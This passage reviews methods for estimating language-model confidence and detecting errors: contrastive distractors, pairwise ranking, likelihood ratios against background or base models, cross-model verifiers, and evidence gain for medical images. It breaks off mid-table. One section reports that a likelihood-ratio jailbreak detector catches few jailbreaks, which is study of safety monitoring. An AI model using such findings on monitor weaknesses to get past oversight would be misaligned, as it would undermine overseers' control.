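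*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) compares ways of obtaining evidence about parts of a compound answer. Paired multiple-choice questions achieved higher Macro-F1 than independent true/false questions on both benchmarks, but Macro-F1 measures whether final classifications are correct and does not test calibration. Paired questions may well be better for choosing an answer, and independent ones for exposing unjustified confidence.

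### Later tests of distractors

In the most informative follow-up, *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, a different research group (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) reran DINCO on four small models, using 2,000 questions from four datasets on mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions.

| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, DINCO | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, DINCO | Accuracy, usual answers | Accuracy, DINCO's answers |
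|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.101 | 0.510 | 0.762 | 57.6% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.117 | 0.684 | 0.756 | 64.4% | 52.2% |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.749 | 66.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.408 | 0.558 | 0.566 | 51.6% | 32.7% |

DINCO improved both measures considerably on three models but made calibration much worse on Gemma 2-2B. The two methods scored different sets of answers, which complicates the comparison. In this test DINCO took its main answer from beam search, which was less accurate than the model's usual answer. Hedna and colleagues attribute the failure on Gemma 2-2B to the classifier's weights, but those weights cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because they are not used to choose the answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had good results with the newer Gemma-3-4B, where ECE fell from 0.300 to 0.121. As Hedna and colleagues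 suggest, scoring the usual answer and using beam search only for distractors might solve part of the problem.

Hedna and colleagues also tested a simpler score of their own. It takes P(True) for the answer and its rivals and converts the values into shares that add up to 1, without overlap weights or repeated sampling. For multiple-choice questions, the rivals are the other options. For open questions, the model generates four. On Llama 3.2-3B, the score reduced ECE to 0.065, from 0.161 for plain P(True). It ranked answers less well than DINCO on every model except Gemma. The experimenters also had to choose a setting for each model family that controls how sharply the shares differ. On a fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, none of the six settings they tried helped. The best had an ECE of 0.257, slightly worse than the model's stated confidence at 0.247.

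That score was mainly meant for training the model. When the type of question changes, the system compares stated confidence with the normalised score and makes small updates to the model's weights to bring the two closer. After training on only 6% to 26% of the questions, the four models had ECEs between 0.050 and 0.110, equal to or better than DINCO's. Their AUROCs, however, were between 0.521 and 0.643. On Phi 3.5-Mini, the training halved ECE but reduced AUROC from 0.600 to 0.521, so the model's confidence became more accurate on average but almost useless for picking out its errors.

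*DirEAG* (2026), which combines repeated answers and stated confidences on mathematical problems, treats DINCO as complementary to its own method. DINCO adds distractors as new evidence, while DirEAG makes better use of the answers and confidences already collected. Both need several model calls per question, which is likely to be the main practical objection to them.

### Comparing confidence between questions

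DINCO compares an answer with other answers to the same question, whereas relative confidence estimation compares it with the model's answers to other questions. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) proposed relative confidence estimation as another remedy for saturation. An earlier study by Shrivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of all questions across 12 datasets. Judging which of two answers deserves more confidence may be easier than deciding whether one answer deserves 85% or 90%.

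The model first answers all the questions. Each question then goes into several random pairs, and for each pair the model sees both questions with its answers and picks the one it is more confident it answered correctly. These preferences are noisy and sometimes circular, so a ranking method finds the scores that fit them best. Shrivastava and colleagues tried three such methods from games and statistics.

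Elo, the chess rating system, treats each question as a player and each preference as a match. In the default setting all questions start at 1,000 points, and the expected chance that question i beats question j is

P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Sⱼ − Sᵢ)/400))

After each match, the winner's rating rises by 400 × (1 − P(winner wins)) points and the loser's falls by the same amount. Two new questions have equal chances, so their first match moves them from 1,000 points each to 1,200 and 800. The higher-rated question would then have a 91% chance of winning a second match. Another win would raise its rating by only 36 points, while a loss would move both ratings by 364.

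The Bradley-Terry model fits all scores at once, using P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). TrueSkill, a rating system for games, gives each question an estimated score and an uncertainty that shrinks as matches accumulate. The choice of method made little difference, though TrueSkill did best on three of the five models.

The experiments covered 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. The main measure was selective accuracy, which ranks the answers by confidence, keeps only the top share, and averages the accuracy over all possible shares. The best ranking method for each model beat directly stated confidence by 6.1 percentage points on Llama 3.1 405B, 4.1 on GPT-4, 3.2 on both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 1.1 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The advantage over a version of self-consistency that also used stated confidences was smaller, averaging 1.7 points, and was slightly negative on Claude.

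On AUROC, that second comparison is less favourable to TrueSkill. Averaged over the five models, TrueSkill reached 0.753, self-consistency 0.741 and direct prompting 0.645. The gain over direct prompting is solid, but TrueSkill beat self-consistency only on Llama (0.856 to 0.774) and Gemini (0.713 to 0.700). Without Llama, self-consistency would have had the higher average.

Some of the ranking reflects the difficulty of the questions more than the quality of the answers. GPT-4o's selective accuracy was 81.9% when it saw only the questions and judged which was harder, 87.2% when it also saw its answers, and 84.0% with direct prompting. Asking it to reason before choosing lowered selective accuracy slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%, partly because it invented evidence for both options. With more comparisons, Llama's advantage over self-consistency grew from 2.2 points at five calls per question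 to 4.9 at fifteen, but GPT-4o gained nothing beyond ten calls.

All five models are now old, and direct follow-ups on newer ones are hard to find. The benefit was smallest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Shrivastava and colleagues attribute to its good absolute judgements. If newer models generally state their confidence better, as the small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues suggests, relative comparisons may add less.

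The scores are also not probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry model, multiplying every score by ten leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so you cannot tell from the preferences alone whether the model gets most of the questions right or most of them wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the final scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If three answers have a 97%, 95% and 93% chance of being right, even a perfect ranking would give the last one a score of 0. Adding a much harder question to the set would raise that score, even though the answer stayed the same.

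Shrivastava and colleagues don't report expected calibration error (ECE) because a model can achieve a perfect ECE by stating its average accuracy every time. As with other contrastive scores, turning the ranks into probabilities requires a conversion fitted on questions with known answers. With this method, a new question would also need to be compared with questions from that set, since a single answer has no rank.

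## Comparing one model's score with another's

DINCO and relative confidence estimation take all their numbers from the model that gave the answer. Other methods use a second model as an outside reference, and the simplest of these computes the log-likelihood ratio of a text under the two models.

### Cancelling the background

An influential version of this idea comes from work on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data. A classifier has to give every input one of the labels it was trained on, and it often does so with high confidence even when none of them applies. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in identifying bacteria from genomic sequences. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown, which a classifier trained on the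 known classes would mislabel.

A model trained to estimate how probable each input is can rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable than familiar ones, which makes it unreliable for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues trained such a model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and it gave higher probabilities to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that was not in its training data. Using these probabilities to detect the digits gave an AUROC of 0.089, far worse than guessing. The cause was the empty black pixels around the object, which are easy to predict. The share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with the image's log-probability. In DNA, the proportion of the bases G and C had a similar effect.

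The remedy starts by splitting an input x into a background part x_B, such as the black pixels, and a meaningful part x_S, such as the shape of a shirt. If the two parts are independent, p(x) = p(x_B) × p(x_S). Now take a main model p and a background model q, which captures the general statistics of the data but not its meaningful patterns. The log-likelihood ratio is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

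= [log p(x_B) − log q(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log q(x_S)]

If both models capture the background equally well, the background term is zero, and the difference between their scores depends only on the meaningful part of the input. The subtraction uses scores for whole inputs, so nobody has to label which pixels are background.

The comparison removes the effect of the background only if both models predict black pixels equally well. Suppose the main model assigns each black pixel a log-probability 0.01 higher than the other model does. The background then adds 6 points to the score of an image with 600 black pixels but only 3 to that of an image with 300, so the score again depends partly on how empty the image is. If the gap were the same size for every image, the ranking would not change.

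Ren and colleagues obtain q by training a model of the same design on the same data, after replacing some of the pixels or bases at random with other values. Replacing 10% to 20% of them usually worked well. The noise has to be strong enough to destroy the shapes but weak enough to preserve the overall statistics. Choosing its level requires some examples of unfamiliar data, real or simulated.

The ratio raised the AUROC on images of clothes and digits from 0.089 to 0.994, but bacteria were harder. The main model learned from ten known classes of bacteria, and the test used short DNA fragments from 60 classes that biologists discovered later. The ratio's AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.626 for plain likelihood and 0.697 for the best of the other methods. At a threshold with an 80% true-positive rate, its false-positive rate was still 47%. Bacteria closely related to the known classes tended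 to be the hardest to detect. One competing method scored 0.942 on the images and 0.525 on the bacteria, so easy image tests are a poor guide to harder problems.

### From random words to base models

In theory, the best score for this task is the ratio between an input's probability under the unfamiliar distribution and its probability under the familiar one (the Neyman-Pearson lemma). But nobody knows the unfamiliar distribution in advance, so every method has to substitute a guess. Using plain likelihood amounts to guessing that all unfamiliar inputs are equally probable.

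Gangal and colleagues (2020) applied the ratio to dialogue systems, which need to detect requests outside their domain. They trained their background model on random combinations of words. Jin and colleagues (2022) made a more natural choice, pairing the original GPT-2 with a fine-tuned version, which had been trained further on a narrower set of texts. They used this pair only as a baseline, and their own method beat it.

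Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, returned to the pairing, using larger models, Llama 2 and Mistral. A base model has learned from a broad range of text, so it can reasonably stand in for whatever a specialised system might encounter. Many developers also already have both models. On three sets of requests to dialogue systems, the ratio from the 7-billion-parameter Llama had AUROCs between 0.917 and 0.994. On the same data, Gangal's method scored between 0.883 and 0.981 when rerun, and Jin's between 0.902 and 0.990.

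The table gives a selection of results for that Llama model, without any examples of the unfamiliar text for training.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC, plain likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests in known categories (SNIPS) | Requests in other categories | 0.912 | 0.993 |
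| Requests in known categories (CLINC150) | Requests in other categories | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Normal email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Normal text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The rise from 0.008 to 1.000 overstates the improvement, because an AUROC of 0.008 means that plain likelihood already separates the two collections almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Reversing it would have given 0.992. The direction is wrong because the newsgroup posts are much longer than the sentences from SST-2, and longer texts have lower probabilities. The ratio's advantage is that it gets the direction right in advance. This matters because the direction of plain likelihood varies, and on the full film reviews it was already correct.

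Text messages are the exception. Zhang and colleagues point to the deliberate misspellings in spam, which break the assumption that unfamiliar text is ordinary language. The base model presumably also assigns the misspellings low probability, so subtracting its score removes the signal that would identify the spam. When they fine-tuned the background model on real spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000. That result supports the theory, but this fine-tuning requires examples of the spam to be detected.

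The ratio can also depend heavily on which text it is computed from. Questions are often too short to identify as unfamiliar, so Zhang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer before they computed the ratio. MetaMath, a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics, responded to a yes-or-no question about nuclear power plants in the United States by working out what percentage of states have one. Such answers are easy to recognise as out of place. With a model fine-tuned on law, the ratio for the answer alone separated legal questions from general ones with an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.392 for the answer given the question. With MetaMath, the answer alone scored lower, at 0.638 compared with 0.739. Only the answer-alone ratio stayed above 0.5 in every test.

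### Grading text with a stronger and a weaker model

Later work has used pairs of models for other purposes. Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025), in *ContrastScore*, grade translations and summaries with two models of different sizes from the same family. An older approach adds up the log-probabilities that one model assigns to the tokens of a text, given the source document. ContrastScore replaces each token's probability with a difference:

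ContrastScore = Σₜ log |p_strong(t) − γ × p_weak(t)|

Here p_strong(t) and p_weak(t) are the probabilities that the two models give to token t, and γ is 0.1. Wang and colleagues borrow the idea from contrastive decoding but reject its ratio for grading. The ratio is 1 whether both models give a token a probability of 0.9 or both give it 0.1, although the token is far more plausible in the first case. When they tested the ratio on summaries, it never agreed with human ratings better than the larger model did by itself.

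With γ at 0.1, the score usually stays close to that of the stronger model. If both models give a token the same probability p, the result is log(0.9p), which is log p minus about 0.105. If the weaker model gives it a probability near zero, the result is about log p. The score changes more when the weaker model gives the token a much higher probability than the stronger model does. In an example from the paper, two translations of a Chinese question differ only in whether they end in "logo" or "product", and human raters prefer "logo". The stronger model gave that word a probability of about 0.0005 and the weaker one 0.066. After the weaker model's probability is multiplied by γ, the absolute difference is 0.006, about thirteen times the stronger model's probability, and this moves the preferred translation into first place.

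The correction in this example happens because the weaker model is right, which fits poorly with the idea of subtracting its faults. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula sometimes favours the weaker model. The formula is also undefined when the weaker model's probability is exactly ten times the stronger one's, because the difference is then zero and zero has no logarithm.

The next table gives correlations with human ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement. The translation scores are averages over three language pairs, and the summary scores are averages over four aspects of quality.

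| Models | Translation, compared with the source | Translation, compared with a human translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B alone | 0.566 | 0.536 | 0.457 |
| ContrastScore, Llama 3B and 1B | 0.482 | 0.546 | 0.474 |
| ContrastScore, Llama 8B and 3B | 0.572 | 0.560 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 7B alone | 0.540 | 0.522 | 0.442 |
| ContrastScore, Qwen 3B and 0.5B | 0.550 | 0.546 | 0.465 |
| ContrastScore, Qwen 7B and 3B | 0.567 | 0.551 | 0.470 |

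Two small models therefore beat one larger model in five of six comparisons, and they ran at least 1.5 times as fast. They lost the sixth by a wide margin, most of which comes from translation out of Hebrew, which both small Llama models judged badly. On summaries, the larger Llama model was easy to beat, since the 1B model alone scored 0.463 and a plain average of the 3B and 1B probabilities scored 0.469. ContrastScore scored only slightly higher, at 0.474. The method also flattens the stronger model's probabilities and sharpens the weaker one's before comparing them, which may account for some of the gain.

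ContrastScore reduces likelihood bias, the tendency to overrate text merely because the model finds it probable. Wang and colleagues measure this bias as the correlation between a text's probability and how far the automatic score exceeds the human one. The correlation fell from 0.381 with Llama 8B alone to 0.240 with the 8B and 3B pair for summaries, and from 0.352 to 0.137 for translations.

Length bias is the correlation between a text's score and its length, so values near zero are best. The same change of method reduced it from 0.344 to 0.201 on summaries, but on translations it went from −0.500 to −0.632, a stronger preference for short texts. The Qwen models' bias on translations moved in the same direction. Wang and colleagues report no clear trend in the translation results, but every pair in their results has a stronger length bias than its larger model alone.

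The method, like any token-by-token comparison, requires two models that divide text into the same tokens. An attempt to combine models from different families failed because their tokens differed. The two models therefore usually come from the same developer and share much of their training, so they probably share some mistakes as well.

### An unaligned model as the reference

A similar ratio might detect jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, tested this in an appendix to a theoretical paper on why a model's behaviour can change within a few tokens. Their theory treats a model as a mixture of components, such as a safe one and an unsafe one. If the unsafe component gives a text a much higher probability than the whole model does, the model has probably switched to unsafe behaviour. The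 score is

log p_unaligned(text) − log p_aligned(text)

where the text can be either the prompt or the response. The aligned model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the test set contained harmless prompts and seven categories of successful jailbreaks.

The detector did badly at a 1% false-positive rate, where random guessing would catch 1% of the jailbreaks. The ratio for the response did better than chance in five categories, catching up to 10%, but caught none in the other two. The ratio for the prompt caught at most 7.7%. A classifier trained on the model's activations caught between 66% and 100%.

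Li and colleagues suggest that the poor results could be due to their unaligned model, which was only a proxy for the unsafe component in their theory. This is plausible because, as the derivation by Ren and colleagues shows, the background does not cancel if two models handle ordinary text differently, and such differences could easily hide a small safety signal. But the experiment used only one proxy, so it cannot show whether a better one would help.

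On its own, the aligned model's log-probability for the response caught more jailbreaks than the response ratio in six of the seven categories. For attacks spread over several turns, it caught 57% and the ratio caught 0%. In those six categories, subtracting the proxy's score removed more useful information than it added. The evidence for using this kind of ratio in safety monitoring is therefore weak, although it has performed well at recognising unfamiliar topics.

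### Errors a model repeats confidently

Comparisons within a single model miss some errors that a second model might catch. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time and rejects the alternatives, its samples show no disagreement and it places no confidence in distractors. The small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues included errors of this kind, such as a false origin for the ambulance that the model repeated every time it was resampled.

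Training a model to predict its own accuracy might seem to solve this. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did so with ten open models, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to estimate their accuracy before answering. The experimenters defined accuracy as the probability a model gave to the correct option, and measured how consistent its answers were with

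consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of its probabilities over the M options. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

On topics not used in training, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04, when the models stated a number in words, to 0.73, when the experimenters read the confidence from a small trained probe. But on medical questions, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was close to the true accuracy when the model was right and much too high when the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, even though the true accuracy on many questions was near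 zero.

On arithmetic the result was reversed, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while medical topics differ much more from one another. When the models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the test questions, confidence tended to follow accuracy less and consistency more as the questions grew less like the training data.

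The two measures overlap, because a competent model is usually consistent when it is right. But they diverge on confident errors, where a confidence score is most needed. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may encode a false claim as firmly as a true one, with no internal difference between them. A model can learn from its record where it tends to fail on familiar kinds of question, but what it learns doesn't transfer well to other kinds. The models Yax and colleagues tested were small and answered without written reasoning, so the result may not apply fully to larger reasoning models.

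In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied confident errors. They call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and fifteen further samples all have the same meaning. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply but self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the total.

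They then tested how well different detectors separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives averages over four models and two question sets. Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. The probes are small classifiers trained on activations.

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
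| Answer probability | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Probe on the answering model | 0.909 | 0.807 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.937 | 0.864 |

Semantic entropy fails here by definition, because the experimenters selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so the other results are more informative. Answer probability is barely better than guessing, and P(True) becomes much less useful even though it does not use sampling. The probe's AUROC of 0.807 shows that the activations contain some sign of the error, at least one that a probe trained on labelled examples can detect. When the probe was trained on a different set of questions, its AUROC on self-consistent errors fell to 0.749.

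### Whether a second model catches them

The second model in that experiment reads the answer but does not write one of its own. Tan and colleagues train a probe on its activations and combine the two probes as

score = (1 − λ) × s_answerer + λ × s_verifier

This is a weighted average, so the second model provides additional evidence rather than a baseline to subtract. The method improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test, including those on a new set of questions, where the average AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.828.

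Much of the benefit seems to come from using a more knowledgeable model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the answering model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding Llama3.1-70B raised it to 0.879, but the probe on that larger model alone reached 0.874. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best value of λ was 1, which ignores the answering model. A small verifier can also help. Llama3.2-3B alone was slightly worse than the answering model, at 0.813, but combining the two gave 0.845, so the smaller model must have contributed different information. A small verifier from the Qwen family added less, reaching 0.836.

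A second model can help only if it does not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues report that on questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in 9.6% of cases. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single pair of models, and the larger one could probably answer many of the questions correctly.

Other studies report much higher figures, partly because they use a different denominator. Suppose models A and B each get 30 of 100 questions wrong, both fail on 15 of the same questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 10. They agree on 67% of the questions that both get wrong (10 of 15), B repeats 33% of A's errors (10 of 30), and they share a wrong answer on 22% of the questions that at least one gets wrong (10 of 45). The 33% is the relevant figure for deciding whether B can check A.

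*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and finds substantial agreement across large collections of models. On one leaderboard, a vision version of Llama and its text-only relative gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87% of theirs. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. The study also finds that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but will be less useful for catching each other's.

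Shared errors are also a problem for the log-likelihood ratio. If two models give a false statement similarly high probabilities, subtracting their log-probabilities leaves a ratio near zero. The ratio can also be near zero for a true statement that both models have learned equally well.

The choice of second model makes a large difference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sampled five answers per question from each model on GPQA Diamond and counted shared wrong answers as a proportion of the cases where at least one model was wrong. Across four pairs of models, this proportion ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore be good or bad checks on each other.

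Adding more models reduces the problem, though a few errors are nearly universal. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. All 37 failed on 160 of the questions, about 1.3%. If the models had chosen at random among the wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong answer.

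## Comparing an answer with and without its evidence

Comparing two models cannot reveal a mistake that both make. Another comparison needs only one model. It keeps the question and answer fixed, removes the image or document that should support the answer, and measures how much the answer's probability changes. This can reveal when a model answers questions about a picture without using it.

### Evidence gain

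Let s be the answer, x the question and e the evidence. Evidence gain is

G = log p(s | x, e) − log p(s | x)

This is a log-likelihood ratio with the same model in both terms. G is positive when the evidence makes the answer more probable and negative when it makes the answer less probable. If G is close to zero, the answer is about equally probable with or without the evidence.

In an invented example, a model must name the colour of a banana in a photograph. Without the photograph, it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.80 and "green" 0.05.

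| Photograph | Model's answer | Probability without the photograph | Probability with it | G | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unripe banana | Green | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 | Yes |
| Ripe banana | Yellow | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Ripe banana under a green lamp | Green | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 | No |

Evidence gain measures whether the photograph influenced the answer, not whether the answer is right. The two "green" answers have the same gain, though the lamp misled the model in one of them. The right answer "yellow" has almost no gain because the model already gave it a probability of 0.80 without the photograph. That probability could rise only to 1, so G could not exceed 0.22. A low gain is therefore a warning sign only when the question cannot be answered reliably without the evidence.

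Evidence gain also has a second interpretation, which Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, derive from Bayes' rule:

G = log p(e | x, s) − log p(e | x)

The last term is the same for every answer, so for a given question and image, ranking answers by gain is the same as ranking them by how probable each one makes the image. This holds exactly only if the model's probabilities without an image equal the average of its probabilities over all the images that might have come with the question, which is not guaranteed for a real model.

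### Misleading documents

A false document can influence an answer as much as a true one. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave six models trivia questions with correct, incorrect or irrelevant documents. The correct documents came with the dataset. A language model created the incorrect ones by replacing every reference to the right answer with a wrong alternative. The irrelevant ones belonged to other, dissimilar questions. The table shows the accuracy of three models.

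| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% | 88.8% | 35.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 90.6% | 40.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5% | 81.5% | 30.1% | 29.3% |

The incorrect documents changed Llama's answer from right to wrong on at least 35% of the questions. On most of these, the model presumably gave the planted answer, which would have been improbable without the document. The gain for its answer would then be large and positive, as it would be if an accurate document had corrected a mistake.

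Liu and colleagues compute the gain for the reference answer instead of the model's own, so they did not measure this directly. With their version, a false document should produce a negative gain, which makes the measure useful for research into whether a document helped. A deployed system cannot use it, because computing it requires the correct answer.

They therefore also propose a substitute based on activations:

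Ψ = external context score − λ × parametric knowledge score

The external context score measures how similar the activations for the output are to those for the parts of the document that receive the most attention. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the model's feed-forward layers, which hold much of what it learned in training, change the predicted word. The constant λ puts the two scores on the same scale. Liu and colleagues report that Ψ distinguishes correct from incorrect documents significantly better than asking the model how confident it is. But Ψ still measures reliance on the document, so it should work best when a false document conflicts with what the model has learned, and worst when the model has learned nothing about the topic that could conflict with the document.

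The irrelevant documents lowered Gemma's accuracy by about two percentage points and Qwen's by 14. For Qwen, the smallest model, they did as much damage as false documents. If unrelated text can change answers this much, a reference made by replacing the evidence with other text doesn't necessarily show what the model would have done with no evidence.

### Choosing a null input

A null input stands in for the missing evidence, and each option has a drawback. Deleting the image leaves a question about a picture that isn't there, which may be an unusual prompt for the model. Holtzman and colleagues used a neutral phrase to avoid a similar problem with text. A black image probably makes answers such as "black" or "at night" more likely. A distorted image may still show what the question asks about.

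Asadi and colleagues tested two of these options on four medical models that answer questions about scans and tissue samples. They computed the log-probabilities of the answers with the real image, with a rotated, cropped and blurred copy, and with no image. The table gives the correlation between the log-probabilities with the real image and those in each of the other two conditions.

| Model | Distorted image | No image |
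|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5-7B | 0.999 | 0.957 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.975 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.938 | 0.777 |

For three of the models, distorting the image hardly changed the relative probabilities of the answers. Asadi and colleagues conclude that distorted images are a poor reference. This is plausible, because a tumour usually remains visible in a slightly rotated and blurred scan, so the difference between the model's probabilities for the original and distorted images is mostly noise.

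The case for removing the image entirely is less clear. For the same three models, the correlations between log-probabilities with and without the image were still between 0.957 and 0.975. Some of this similarity must come from the answers, since a long or oddly worded answer has a low log-probability with or without an image. Correlation is also a crude test because it ignores uniform changes. If removing the image lowered every log-probability by 2, the correlation would be 1 even though every answer had an evidence gain of 2.

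### Detecting errors about medical images

Asadi and colleagues use evidence gain in a detector called Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain (CEBaG). It looks for hallucinations, which they define as answers that contradict the image. After the model has answered, the detector scores the same answer twice, with the image and without it, and calculates

CEBaG = σ × (1 + |G| / L)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities when the image is present. The idea behind σ is that an invented answer tends to mix very predictable function words with improbable content words. A higher score is meant to indicate a hallucination.

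Suppose an answer has four tokens and a σ of 0.8. If the image raises or lowers the answer's log-probability by 2, the score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, because the formula uses the absolute value of the change. If the image has no effect, the score is 0.8.

This fits badly with the method's motivation. Asadi and colleagues describe weak sensitivity to the image as a mark of hallucination, but an answer that ignores the image receives the lowest score that its σ allows. They justify the formula by arguing that a large change may mean the model failed to reconcile the image with its expectations. That may sometimes be true, but one would also expect a large change when a model reads a surprising scan correctly. The formula would also give any one-token answer a score of zero, whatever the image showed, because the standard deviation over a single token is zero.

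Asadi and colleagues tested the four models on three sets of medical questions and scored one set twice, once in full and once on its open-ended questions alone. CEBaG had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 resulting combinations. The table gives the averages. The vision-amplified version of semantic entropy contrasts answers sampled with the original image and answers sampled with distorted ones.

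| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.574 |
| Vision-amplified semantic entropy | 0.596 |
| Evidence term, \|G\| / L, alone | 0.590 |
| σ alone | 0.670 |
| CEBaG | 0.679 |

Nearly all of CEBaG's advantage comes from σ, which does not compare the answer with and without its evidence. Adding the evidence term raises the average AUROC by only 0.009 and lowers the score in some of the 16 combinations. The evidence term alone is no better than the vision-amplified method, so the results do not show that removing the image works better for detection than distorting it.

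Asadi and colleagues also tried a version with an adjustable weight, which they chose separately for each model and dataset using the test labels. Its average AUROC was 0.719, but the best weight ranged from −5 to 2.75, and no single weight achieved a quarter of the improvement across all models and datasets. The effect of the image on an answer's probability is therefore informative in many cases, but its meaning seems to vary between models and datasets.

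CEBaG takes little compute because it needs only one generated answer and two scoring passes, while the vision-amplified method needs about twenty generated answers. But its average AUROC of 0.679 is weak for medical use, and individual results ranged from 0.575 to 0.820. Another AI model produced the labels by comparing each response with a reference answer, and Asadi and colleagues say the method still needs testing on labels from clinicians.

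### Training a probe with blank images

Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR) makes the comparison only during training. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) take a model that accepts images and text and leave it unchanged. They run it twice on every training question, once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. In each run, they record the final layer's activations just before the model begins its answer. A single small probe turns each set of activations into a confidence between 0 and 1.

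The training has three objectives. The first is an ordinary classification loss, which teaches the probe to predict whether the model's answer to the real image is right. The second is the Brier score, which improves calibration. The third is a ranking loss:

ranking loss = average over correct answers of max(0, γ − (c_real − c_black))

c_real and c_black are the probe's confidences with the real and black images, and γ is the smallest gap that avoids a penalty. If γ is 0.10 and the probe gives 0.70 with the real image and 0.65 with the black one, the penalty is 0.05. If the confidence with the black image is 0.55 instead, there is no penalty.

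Khanmohammadi and colleagues apply this loss only to correct answers because they see no reason to prefer either direction for wrong ones. A model can be wrong because it ignored the picture or misread it. But a model may also answer correctly without using the picture, as when it says that a banana is yellow, and the loss still trains the probe to produce a gap. The probe might even satisfy the loss by learning to recognise black images, without learning how the model uses real ones. Only the probe's performance on real images can show whether the training helps.

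In use, the system needs only one pass with the real image, because the comparison was already used to train the probe. The score is available before the model writes anything, so a system could send a doubtful question to a person without generating an answer. This also means the score cannot distinguish between two answers to the same question.

The experiments used five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The probes were trained on 20,000 questions from GQA, a dataset of short questions about everyday images. The test had about 30,500 questions from seven datasets. One was GQA, and the others covered subjects including medical images, financial charts and college-level problems. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer was right and agreed with human judges on 98.3% of a sample of 350.

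| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.380 | 0.557 |
| Confidence stated in a second response | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| InternalInspector, a larger probe on all layers | 0.083 | 0.749 |
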